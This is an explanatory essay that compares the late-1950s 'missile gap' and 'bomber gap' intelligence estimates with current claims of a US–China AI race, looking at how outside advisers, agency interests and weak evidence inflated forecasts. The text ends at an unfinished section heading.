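# Outside advisers and claims of a race, from the missile gap to AI

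## What a race claim says and who gives the advice

The "missile gap" was the belief, widespread in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union had built or would soon build far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. These missiles, known as ICBMs, can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers in service by mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the number at 10 to 25 and later lowered it again, according to a 1968 review in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites a still lower figure of four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones, from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked at the RAND Corporation,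 a research institute.

Many of the people who raised the alarm about a missile gap did not work for the intelligence agencies. Some sat on a committee that President Eisenhower had appointed, some were campaigning to succeed him, and some worked at RAND. Today the rival is China and the technology is artificial intelligence. The White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance", as Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Commissions, think tanks, AI companies and independent writers have told the government much the same. Do they have better evidence than the missile forecasters had? If not, would anyone find out before the government had acted on their advice?

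Race framing presents the development of a technology as a contest that one side will win and its rival will lose. It is broader than "arms race". According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most scholars avoid that term for AI as a whole because AI has many uses and is not a particular weapon, though they accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could be part of the competition. A gap estimate is more specific and states how far apart two sides' capabilities are, in numbers, months or resources, now or at a future date. For example, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, put American frontier models (the most capable at a given time) at least several months ahead of Chinese ones.

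### Four propositions in one claim

Someone who announces that the country is in a race and must win it usually asserts four things together:

- the rival can do it;
- the rival is trying to do it;
- finishing first brings a lasting advantage;
- going faster is the best response.

An invented case shows how easily the separate claims in a race claim can be confused. Satellite photographs show that country B has built a dry dock long enough for an aircraft carrier. An adviser to its neighbour, country A, works out that B could launch six carriers in ten years. A newspaper reports that B is heading for a fleet of six. A senator warns that whoever has the larger fleet will permanently control the strait between the two countries, and A's navy asks for the money to build eight. Nobody has lied, but the photographs are good evidence only of a dock, and all anyone has established is that B can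 build large ships. B may want the dock for oil tankers. If B does order carriers, A might be able to sink them with cheap submarines, and then the fleet would not bring lasting control. Even if the danger is real, submarines or a treaty may serve A better than eight carriers would.

Intelligence analysts distinguish capability, what a rival could build, from intention, what it has decided to build. The missile forecasts of the late 1950s blurred the two. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the agencies had projected how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, and that the public compared this maximum with what the United States actually planned to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the figures now described what the Soviets would probably do.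 Probable deployment was the right thing to estimate, but the resulting projection of 140 to 200 missiles was still wrong.

A country that misjudges a rival's intentions can start a sprint, a crash programme to reach a technology first because it believes the rival is trying to do the same. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, but the American scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew.

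For AI, the argument over intention is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence would go far beyond that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces an argument that a "race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise finds that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, according to Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026). The heads of several Chinese AI companies do say they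 want to build AGI, on far smaller budgets than their American competitors. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", under pressure from scarce resources and government policy.

Anthropic describes China differently. It says the Chinese Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Both descriptions can be true, since a government can want to lead in AI without racing to build AGI. Neither can rule out a secret programme, and public plans are weak evidence about whether one exists. Stronger evidence against a secret programme is that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to bring the country's computing capacity under central control, which Transformer calls necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI.

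The case for a lasting advantage rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Such a lead is usually said to come from feedback. Once AI systems do much of AI research, a better system helps to build a still better one, and a lead of a few months may grow until nobody can close it.

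Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, answer that AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about the method. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same type. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to copy. They also accept that self-improving AI could produce a durable lead if its returns were exponential, but they doubt the returns would be, because limits on hardware and electricity would slow progress.

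The main question is whether a lead builds on itself faster than rivals can catch up. Anthropic expects that it will. It argues that more compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, allows more experiments, which lead to better methods and better models, and that those models then help to build their successors. The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But, like its critics, it warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

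A person can believe that China is able, willing and dangerous if it wins, and still think that speeding up is the wrong response. Aschenbrenner's case for speed includes safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that a race shortens the time for that work, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. A worried government also has other options. In May 2026 Anthropic mainly recommended holding China back, by tightening controls on chip exports and by stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. In September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He still counted AI in the hands of authoritarian powers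 among the dangers.

### Who gives the advice

An outside adviser is a person or body that advises a government or company on strategy from outside its chain of command. The most formal kind is a commission, such as Eisenhower's Gaither committee, which reported in 1957. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

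Think tanks are permanent research institutes funded by contracts and grants, so it matters who funds them. Both RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which shaped thinking about AI and China under President Biden, took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Transformer reports this and discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder. Consultants and technical experts work more directly with the evidence. In 1958–59, the CIA consulted 40 advisers from industry, universities and elsewhere in government about missiles. AI companies also advise the government, through testimony and policy papers, while selling to it and lobbying over the rules it sets for them. Individuals give advice too, sometimes in an essay. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his, and by May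 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

These interests are a reason to check the advisers' claims, but they do not make the claims false. Excluding everyone with an interest would often leave nobody who understands the technology. Thielmann describes this problem in missile defence, where the government, to judge a foreign system well, often hires the firms that could win the contract to counter it.

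Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. An honest forecast that turns out too high is therefore not threat inflation, and neither was the fear of a German bomb in 1942. The country that poses the threat can also inflate it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed it.

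### From evidence to decision

Advice about a rival develops in steps, from raw evidence to an estimate, then to a public phrase, a recommendation and a decision. The claim of a missile gap went through all of these steps.

In a briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, wrote that monitoring of test firings and photographs of the test range had shown beyond doubt that the Soviets had an ICBM, and had shown roughly how well it worked. He called the evidence on how many they were making and deploying "fragmentary and equivocal". Such estimates can be wrong because a rival hides some things and fakes others. Both problems are probably worse for AI than for missiles. Nobody can count AI from the air, and the AI expert Missy Cummings, whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay cites, argues that AI advances are relatively easy to fake.

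The next step was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question, with dissents in footnotes. Kent's staff would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt they had to because the threat was so grave and defence planners needed figures. Where they lacked evidence, they assumed that the Soviets could build many missiles, that missiles suited Soviet strategy, and that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not prove a lack of deployment. An agency's interests can also influence the estimate at this stage. Air Force intelligence often argued for higher numbers than the CIA, and the Air Force stood to gain from a larger threat. The Army often dissented in favour of lower numbers. In the text published as the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the Air Force's intelligence chief expected a figure near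 the top of the 140–200 range, and every member of the board thought more than 200 unlikely. The entire range was too high, though the disagreement behind it may have looked like caution. Competitive analysis, in which separate teams receive the same evidence and someone compares their conclusions, might expose a shared assumption, but it cannot supply the missing photographs.

The agencies kept their estimates secret and made no comparison with American forces. Politicians and officials made that comparison in public, and "missile gap" became the common phrase for it. The phrase includes no number, date or probability. By October 1960 John F. Kennedy, then running for president, was telling television viewers that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles.

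A phrase that vague will support almost any recommendation, so this is where an adviser's own interests can most easily influence the advice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use the AI race to argue against regulating AI companies. Others have drawn contradictory conclusions about chips. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to keep China from reaching AGI. Under President Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology, and preferred Chinese AI on American chips to Chinese AI on Chinese chips.

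The decision at the end of this chain often produces new evidence for the original claim. Liu and Widder (2026) give an example in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. American export controls led Nvidia to design a weaker processor for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained a strong model on it. Officials in Washington took that success as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media took it as proof that controls do not work.

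A rival's response can also make a claim of a race come true. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Each side sees the other spending, cannot be sure why, and spends more, even if neither wants a contest. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge University essay series worry that describing AI as a race could be self-fulfilling in this way, whether or not the description is accurate. Academics had already given this warning in 2018. If China began a sprint to AGI next year, that would not show that the people who announced one years earlier had been right, because their announcement could have helped cause it.

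### What each kind of evidence can show

Declassified papers record what officials believed and what information they had. Kent's note is valuable because he wrote it before the correction, when he could not know how wrong the numbers would prove. Memoirs are written with hindsight, and Ellsberg knew the outcome when he wrote his. Comparing many cases helps to show whether the missile gap was typical, but notorious mistakes are easier to find than sound warnings that governments quietly acted on.

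Company records are better evidence of what people did than of why they did it. The dates of Aschenbrenner's essay and fund, for example, are equally consistent with his seeking investors and with his putting money behind what he believed. Measurements of AI models can establish how far apart two models are on a set of tasks at a given date. That helps show whether a rival is able to compete, but it is weak evidence of whether the rival is trying to. Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions. If a model assumes that the winner takes everything, its players may well cut corners on safety, but that result is not evidence that a real winner would take everything. Experiments can test how people respond to talk of a race, but the subjects are usually volunteers who do not make decisions about missiles or answer to voters.

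## Declassified estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles

The missile gap followed an earlier "bomber gap". In the mid-1950s American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in heavy bombers, which could carry nuclear weapons between continents. By 1958 they had abandoned that forecast but were already making a similar one about missiles. The US government has since declassified the main National Intelligence Estimates on both subjects, so the forecasts can be compared with what the Soviet Union built.

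### Bombers, 1954 to 1958

The Soviet Union first showed its new jet bomber, which Americans called the Bison, over Moscow in the spring of 1954. At an air show on 13 July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons flying past in three groups. Air Force intelligence inferred that the Soviets had about twice that many and that the factory was building them faster than anyone had thought. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, which introduces a collection of the estimates, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten aircraft past the stand more than once and probably had no others. The journalist Fred Kaplan calls this an unconfirmed theory in a chapter of his 1983 history that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

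The forecasts rose steeply after the show. The table includes a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear. An SNIE is a special estimate on a single question.

| Estimate | Forecast for | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | mid-1959 | about 100 jets |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | mid-1959 | 400 Bison, 300 Bear |
| SNIE 11-6-57 (1957) | mid-1960 | 500 Bison, 300 Bear |
| SNIE 11-7-58 (1958) | mid-1960 | 100–200 of all types, including tankers |

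In the end the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. The 1954 forecast of about 100 jets, made before the air show, was therefore much more accurate than the next two.

The analysts got from 28 aircraft to 800 through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable. The Fili factory in Moscow made all the Bisons. Americans could not go inside, but they could watch aircraft take off, and German aerial photographs captured in the war showed the size of the buildings. Air Force analysts used the floor space to estimate how many bombers the plant could produce, and concluded that it made them in batches of ten. American aircraft companies had found that production speeds up at a predictable rate as a factory gains experience, so the analysts applied this "learning curve" to Fili. They also assumed that Fili worked two shifts and that the Soviets would open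 a second factory once the first reached its peak. They arrived at an estimate of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies, meanwhile, had concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 to destroy their presumed targets. The two figures seemed to confirm each other, although neither came from counting aircraft.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such assumptions can add. If observers see three bombers a month leave a plant, it will make 144 in four years at that rate. If analysts then assume that a second shift immediately doubles output to six a month, and that an identical second plant doubles it again to twelve after two years, the total becomes 24 × 6 + 24 × 12 = 432. Nobody has seen any sign of the extra 288 aircraft. If each assumption independently has an even chance of being right, the chance that both are right is one in four, which a reader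 given only the total cannot know.

In the foreword to NIE 11-56, the agencies described their figures as capabilities that the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire", and added that they could not be confident about this. But a few pages later, in the conclusions, they wrote that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union "will have some 400 BISON and 300 BEAR aircraft". An official who skipped the foreword would have mistaken an estimate of what the Soviets could build for a prediction.

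The Army's intelligence chief objected to the 1957 estimate, citing production rates. The Soviets had about 40 Bisons in service and were making two or three a month. To reach 500 by mid-1960, they would have had to average more than ten a month, starting immediately. He proposed a range of 180 to 500 instead. The Soviets ultimately built about half as many Bisons as the low end of his range.

The strongest evidence against the forecast came from the CIA's economists. The military services were responsible for analysing Soviet forces, but the CIA could study the Soviet economy, and Edward Proctor's group obtained the bomber data to calculate Soviet arms spending. In the attachés' photographs, his staff found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when the aircraft were made, and the dates left too little time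 between batches for the missing aircraft to have been built. Fili was making Bisons in batches of five, so the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the floor space, the air show and everyone's understanding of Soviet intentions. The objection to the sample size was fair, but the Air Force was also treating an assumption about intentions as evidence.

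In Kaplan's account, the dispute ended only because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Analysts could now say that the Soviets still wanted a large force to attack the United States but had decided to build it with missiles. The 1958 special estimate attributed the small number of bombers to a recent Soviet decision to "forego a rapid buildup". The Soviets probably had turned towards missiles, but by the estimate's own figures Bison production had never exceeded three or four a month, so a rapid build-up had never begun.

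### Missiles, 1957 to 1961

In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence had taken its earlier figure for bombers and applied it to ICBMs. A special estimate of December 1957 partly supports this, because the agencies wrote in it that they had "arbitrarily" defined a substantial missile force as 500. The Soviets had only just begun testing the missile at that time. As late as March 1957, the agencies had admitted in NIE 11-5-57 that they had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM.

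From February 1960 the estimates counted launchers rather than missiles, because a missile in storage could not be used to start a war. The next table combines figures from three sources: a study by the CIA historians Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, also in Bird and Bird's collection; the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the text of the September 1961 estimate. The last column comes from the CIA's later analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

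| Estimate | Launchers in | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59 (Feb. 1960) | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end | 4 |
| | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-60 (Aug. 1960) | mid-1961 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| | mid-1963 | 400 (CIA) | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
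| | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (Sept. 1961) | Sept. 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | as main figure | 4 (mid-1961) |
| | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | as main figure | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times too high for the following year. For 1963 it was only about four or five times too high, because by then the Soviets were deploying missiles in large numbers. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during these years.

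Analysts estimated missile numbers by the same method they used for bombers, but with less evidence. In a June 1961 annex on method, the CIA (1961) explained that it based its figures for existing bombers mainly on good information about production and units in service. Indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking played "a much larger role" in its figures for existing missiles. Analysts knew from radar and intercepted signals that the Soviets were testing an ICBM, and they could estimate the factories' floor space from photographs. They then assumed efficient use of the space, a learning curve and additional plants. The February 1960 estimate ranged from the output of one factory to the output of two, and did not allow for the possibility that the Soviets would build hardly any missiles.

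Analysts often relied on American experience to interpret ambiguous evidence, a habit the historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, described as using "the American analogue." The paper traces predictions of 500 Soviet missiles a year to American economic capacity. But the Soviet economy was weaker, and Soviet leaders had different priorities. Until 1960 the army controlled Soviet missiles and had little interest in striking other continents. From 1945 to the early 1960s Soviet leaders spent more on air defence than on long-range nuclear forces.

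American experience could also show that a forecast was wrong. In 1960 Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, then worked out that a Soviet force of 500 would require numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen a building programme of that size, and the Soviets could hardly have hidden one, although they might have concealed a few launch sites.

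The most damaging assumption was that the Soviets would widely deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6. The missile flew well in tests, and analysts took the continued testing as a sign of this. But it was twice the size of the American missiles and used fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long, so each launcher needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile, the SS-7.

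Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and in November he said that one factory had made 250 missiles in a year. American analysts were used to his boasting, but they had little evidence to contradict it. In June 1959 Proctor and Inlow assessed a series of Soviet statements and accepted as fact that mass production had begun. Proctor had used tail numbers to work out that the bomber forecast was wrong, but he had nothing similar for missiles.

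When the agencies tried to correct their method, some senators suspected the administration of making the missile gap disappear by redefining it. In late January 1960, a week after Defence Secretary Gates announced the switch to estimating probable deployment, the Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, opened a hearing by demanding to know why the government had changed its method. The previous defence secretary had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, rightly defended the change, repeatedly answering that the new figures also reflected new evidence.

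### The same evidence and different interests

In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast, so they printed three in one chart, with 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles in mid-1963, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. They all had much the same evidence: a series of test flights, some factories and no confirmed launch site outside the test range.

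The Army, Navy and CIA also made forecasts that suited them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and the Air Force had a weaker case for its share if the Soviet force was small. The Navy was also about to put its own nuclear missiles to sea in Polaris submarines, which the Soviets would find very hard to attack. The CIA had no missiles to buy, but it wanted a role in military analysis, and catching the Air Force in an error was a good way to get one. Its work on the two gaps eventually led the government to widen its responsibilities. Much of the surviving account comes from the CIA's own historians, who give the agency a good deal of credit. Even so, their tables show that the Army and Navy were closer to the truth than the CIA in August 1960 and again in June 1961.

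Self-interest alone does not explain whose estimates were right. The Army and Navy also stood to gain from their low figures, so discounting every interested party would have meant discounting them too. Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took those figures seriously, partly because of the budget rivalry and partly because the head of Navy intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. Both were sensible reasons for caution. The third, which Kaplan considers the most important, was much worse: the low figures implied that American bombers were in no great danger, and by then most officials were convinced that they were.

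The same conflict of interest appeared in an argument over missile tests. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer, told Senator Stuart Symington and then Dulles that the CIA was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and could expect more orders if the Soviet programme was large. The CIA had counted six tests. An interagency committee led by an Air Force colonel found no others and suggested that Lanphier's sources might have included tests of shorter-range missiles. But Lanphier also made the good point that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. If the Soviets had made only six, they could not have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960, as forecast. Lanphier concluded that the CIA must have missed some tests, but over the following months Dulles and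 his staff accepted the count and decided that the forecast was too high.

The Hyland panel, a group of outside experts from missile companies and the armed services, reached a similar view in August 1959. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, it had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July, but there had been only 15. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, and the agencies adopted this view. Yet the panel still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962, a large overestimate.

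Without any sightings, the Air Force argued that the Americans were looking in the wrong places. It kept a long list of suspected launch sites, which it shared with the other agencies only after a formal request. By April 1960 a joint working group had examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and judged four others possible. Some officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, went further. They claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, which meant that no search could prove them wrong.

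British analysts worked from raw intelligence very similar, and perhaps identical, to the Americans', and they estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately. But for most of the period they did poorly on the medium- and intermediate-range missiles aimed at Europe. Analysts in the two countries began from different assumptions, and both intelligence establishments were somewhat conservative. The British success with ICBMs therefore seems to come more from an assumption that happened to suit that kind of missile than from a better method. Still, it shows that the evidence did not require a forecast of hundreds of ICBMs.

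### What the photographs could show

The U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet, began crossing the Soviet Union in 1956. It photographed the test range at Tyuratam in August 1957, but its flights could not establish how many missiles the Soviets had deployed elsewhere. To rule out a large force, the Americans had to search everywhere it might be, and the U-2 made only 24 flights. Analysts narrowed the search to areas near railway lines, reasoning that such heavy missiles had to travel by rail, but the U-2 still had not covered all the lines by 1960. On 1 May that year, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. One of his targets was Plesetsk, the only operational ICBM base in the country. If he had reached it, he would probably have brought back the first pictures of a deployed Soviet ICBM.

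President Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt the missile gap. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reviewed the old estimates and found that they had assumed a second Bison factory, which did not exist. Eisenhower also saw the intelligence from U-2 flights. When Senator Symington brought him Lanphier's claims in August 1958, Eisenhower replied that the senator's sources could not know everything that senior intelligence officials knew. He did not mention the U-2 or the American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests.

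Eisenhower could hardly have acknowledged the U-2 flights publicly. They violated Soviet territory, the Soviet government complained about them, and a public admission would have put them at risk. Almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies knew of the U-2, and no one in Congress did. The need to protect sources limited even testimony behind closed doors. At the January 1960 hearing, Dulles would not explain how the CIA learned of failed Soviet tests. Eisenhower was so worried about the diplomatic damage that he stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, which also reduced the number of photographs. After Powers's capture made the U-2 public, it stopped flying over the Soviet Union, and its successor was also secret.

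Secrecy was only part of Eisenhower's difficulty. Before 1961 he had strong reasons to doubt the missile gap but no proof that the Soviet force was tiny, and his own agencies were still forecasting well over a hundred launchers. Even if he had published every U-2 photograph, his critics could have argued that there might be missiles along the railway lines the planes had missed.

The U-2's successor was Corona, a satellite that photographed the ground and returned the film to earth. It succeeded in August 1960 after a long series of failures. That one mission brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered enough ground for analysts to rule out places where missiles might have been. A mission in December took the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site. As more film arrived in 1961,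 analysts found that many suspected sites contained no missiles, or that construction had barely begun.

Two other sources helped explain the satellite photographs. In October 1960 a new missile blew up on its launch pad at Tyuratam and killed many officials. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to the range, followed by three months without a test, and gradually worked out that the Soviets had a second type of ICBM. That made it more plausible that they had never meant to deploy many of the first. Then, in April 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing to make Western governments plan against a force that did not exist. He also warned that this would change in two or three years. Penkovsky could have been mistaken or planted, and the CIA did not rely on him alone. His report, the explosion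 and the empty sites came from unrelated sources, and all suggested that the Soviets had deployed few ICBMs.

### The estimate of September 1961

Accounts of how the missile gap ended often disagree about the estimated number of Soviet ICBMs and the date of the correction. The declassified texts do not support RAND analyst Ellsberg's recollection of a 1961 estimate of exactly four ICBMs, or some accounts' placement of the correction in June.

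The first of the agencies' two 1961 estimates of the Soviet missile force, NIE 11-8-61 of 7 June, put current strength at 50 to 100 launchers. This was well below the 140 to 200 the agencies had forecast sixteen months earlier, which may be why some writers date the correction to June, but it was still far too high. The CIA had already given the same range in its briefing notes of 8 May, adding that a strict reading of the evidence might give fewer than 50. Over the summer officials decided that 50 to 100 was "probably too high", according to a memorandum that the State Department later published.

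The second was NIE 11-8/1-61, dated 21 September. The agencies estimated "10-25 launchers from which missiles can be fired against the US" and expected little change in the following months. In the State Department text, the low figure allows for a force that could fire only a token salvo, from the test range and perhaps Plesetsk. The high figure allows for bases that the satellites had missed, since the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas most likely to have them. They had reason to be cautious, because the photographs had revealed two possible missile complexes, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, that nobody had suspected.

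Later in the 1960s, when the CIA could reconstruct the whole programme, it arrived at a figure of four. That figure depends on what one counts. The Arms Control Association gives two ICBMs deployed at the end of 1960, while the CIA's table shows four launchers from the middle of that year. Ellsberg's number is therefore about right for the Soviet force, but it is not the number in the September estimate. He may have merged the two in memory, or heard a count of confirmed launchers that did not allow for undiscovered ones. The September estimate was still too high by a factor of between two and a half and six, but it included an explanation of what the analysts could not see.

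The Air Force did not accept the September estimate. Its intelligence chief held that the Soviets already had about 50 intercontinental missile launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies forecast 75 to 125 for that date, and the later count was 91. The September estimate also found that the Soviets had a much larger force of medium-range missiles, with some 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. The agencies had given almost the same figure in June, and the new photographs confirmed it.

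## The Gaither committee and RAND in papers and memoirs

The intelligence estimates of the late 1950s did not compare Soviet forces with American forces or offer advice, but outside advisers did both. The two groups most involved in the missile gap were a committee of private citizens that reported to President Eisenhower in November 1957 and the RAND analysts whose work the committee used.

In December 1957 the White House wanted to know how much of the committee's secret report the Senate had already heard, so CIA director Allen Dulles compared the report with his own closed-door testimony. Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, found no significant statement about Soviet capabilities that he had not already given senators, apart from a few exceptions, some of them still secret. But Dulles had described only Soviet forces,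 while the committee compared them with American forces and added a timetable of how the balance would shift. At a 1976 hearing in the U.S. Congress, a speaker claimed that the committee's report "invented the first missile gap". That is half right, because the committee made the comparison but took the Soviet figures from the agencies.

### What the committee was asked and what it answered

The committee's official name was the Security Resources Panel, but most people called it the Gaither committee, after its first director, Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found RAND. Gaither fell ill in September 1957, and Robert Sprague, who ran an electronics company, took over. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel, its steering committee included the presidents of Williams College and the Brookings Institution, a McKinsey consultant and Robert Prim of Bell Telephone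 Laboratories. Retired officers, a former defence secretary and the president of the broadcaster CBS sat on an advisory group. In all, more than ninety people took part.

Several committee members worked for companies that could expect orders if the government bought more radars and missiles. Some evidence suggests that these ties did not decide their conclusions. Robert Lovett, the former defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the members had reached their conclusions against their own inclination. Halperin's *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* (1961) describes Sprague as reluctant to endorse any spending programme.

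The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) reprints the panel's report, which the government declassified in 1973. The government had asked mainly for a "broad-brush opinion" on how to protect civilians in a nuclear attack, whether by active defences such as fighter aircraft or by passive ones such as shelters. It had also asked the panel to study how well American nuclear forces could deter an attack by threatening retaliation, and the panel made this its main task. Its members concluded that existing defences would do little for civilians, whose safety therefore depended on the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), and that a surprise attack might destroy those bombers on the ground.

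The panel said little about Soviet intentions. It had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion" that the Soviets were expansionist, so it turned to what they could afford. The Soviet economy was more than a third the size of the American one and growing one and a half times as fast, and the two countries were each spending about the same total on arms and heavy industry. If Soviet military spending kept growing as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed constant, the panel wrote, the Soviets might be spending twice as much within a decade. Starting from rough equality, Soviet spending would have to grow about 7 per cent a year for ten years to reach that level.

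The panel thought the Soviets had "probably surpassed us" in developing an ICBM and that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, but made expensive recommendations without waiting for more. It also urged the government to get better intelligence "even if some risks have to be taken". This was good advice, since satellite photographs eventually settled the matter.

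It divided those recommendations by urgency. For $19 billion between 1959 and 1963, the government could protect and enlarge its retaliatory forces. SAC should be able to get perhaps 500 bombers into the air within the warning time, spread its aircraft over more airfields and put many of them in blast-resistant shelters. The first operational American ICBM force should grow from a planned 80 missiles to 600, and the intermediate-range force from 60 to 240. For another $25 billion, the government could build fallout shelters for the whole country, better air defences and a defence against missiles. The defence budget at the time was about $38 billion a year, and the full programme would have added almost $12 billion in its most expensive year.

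### Eisenhower's answer and the leak

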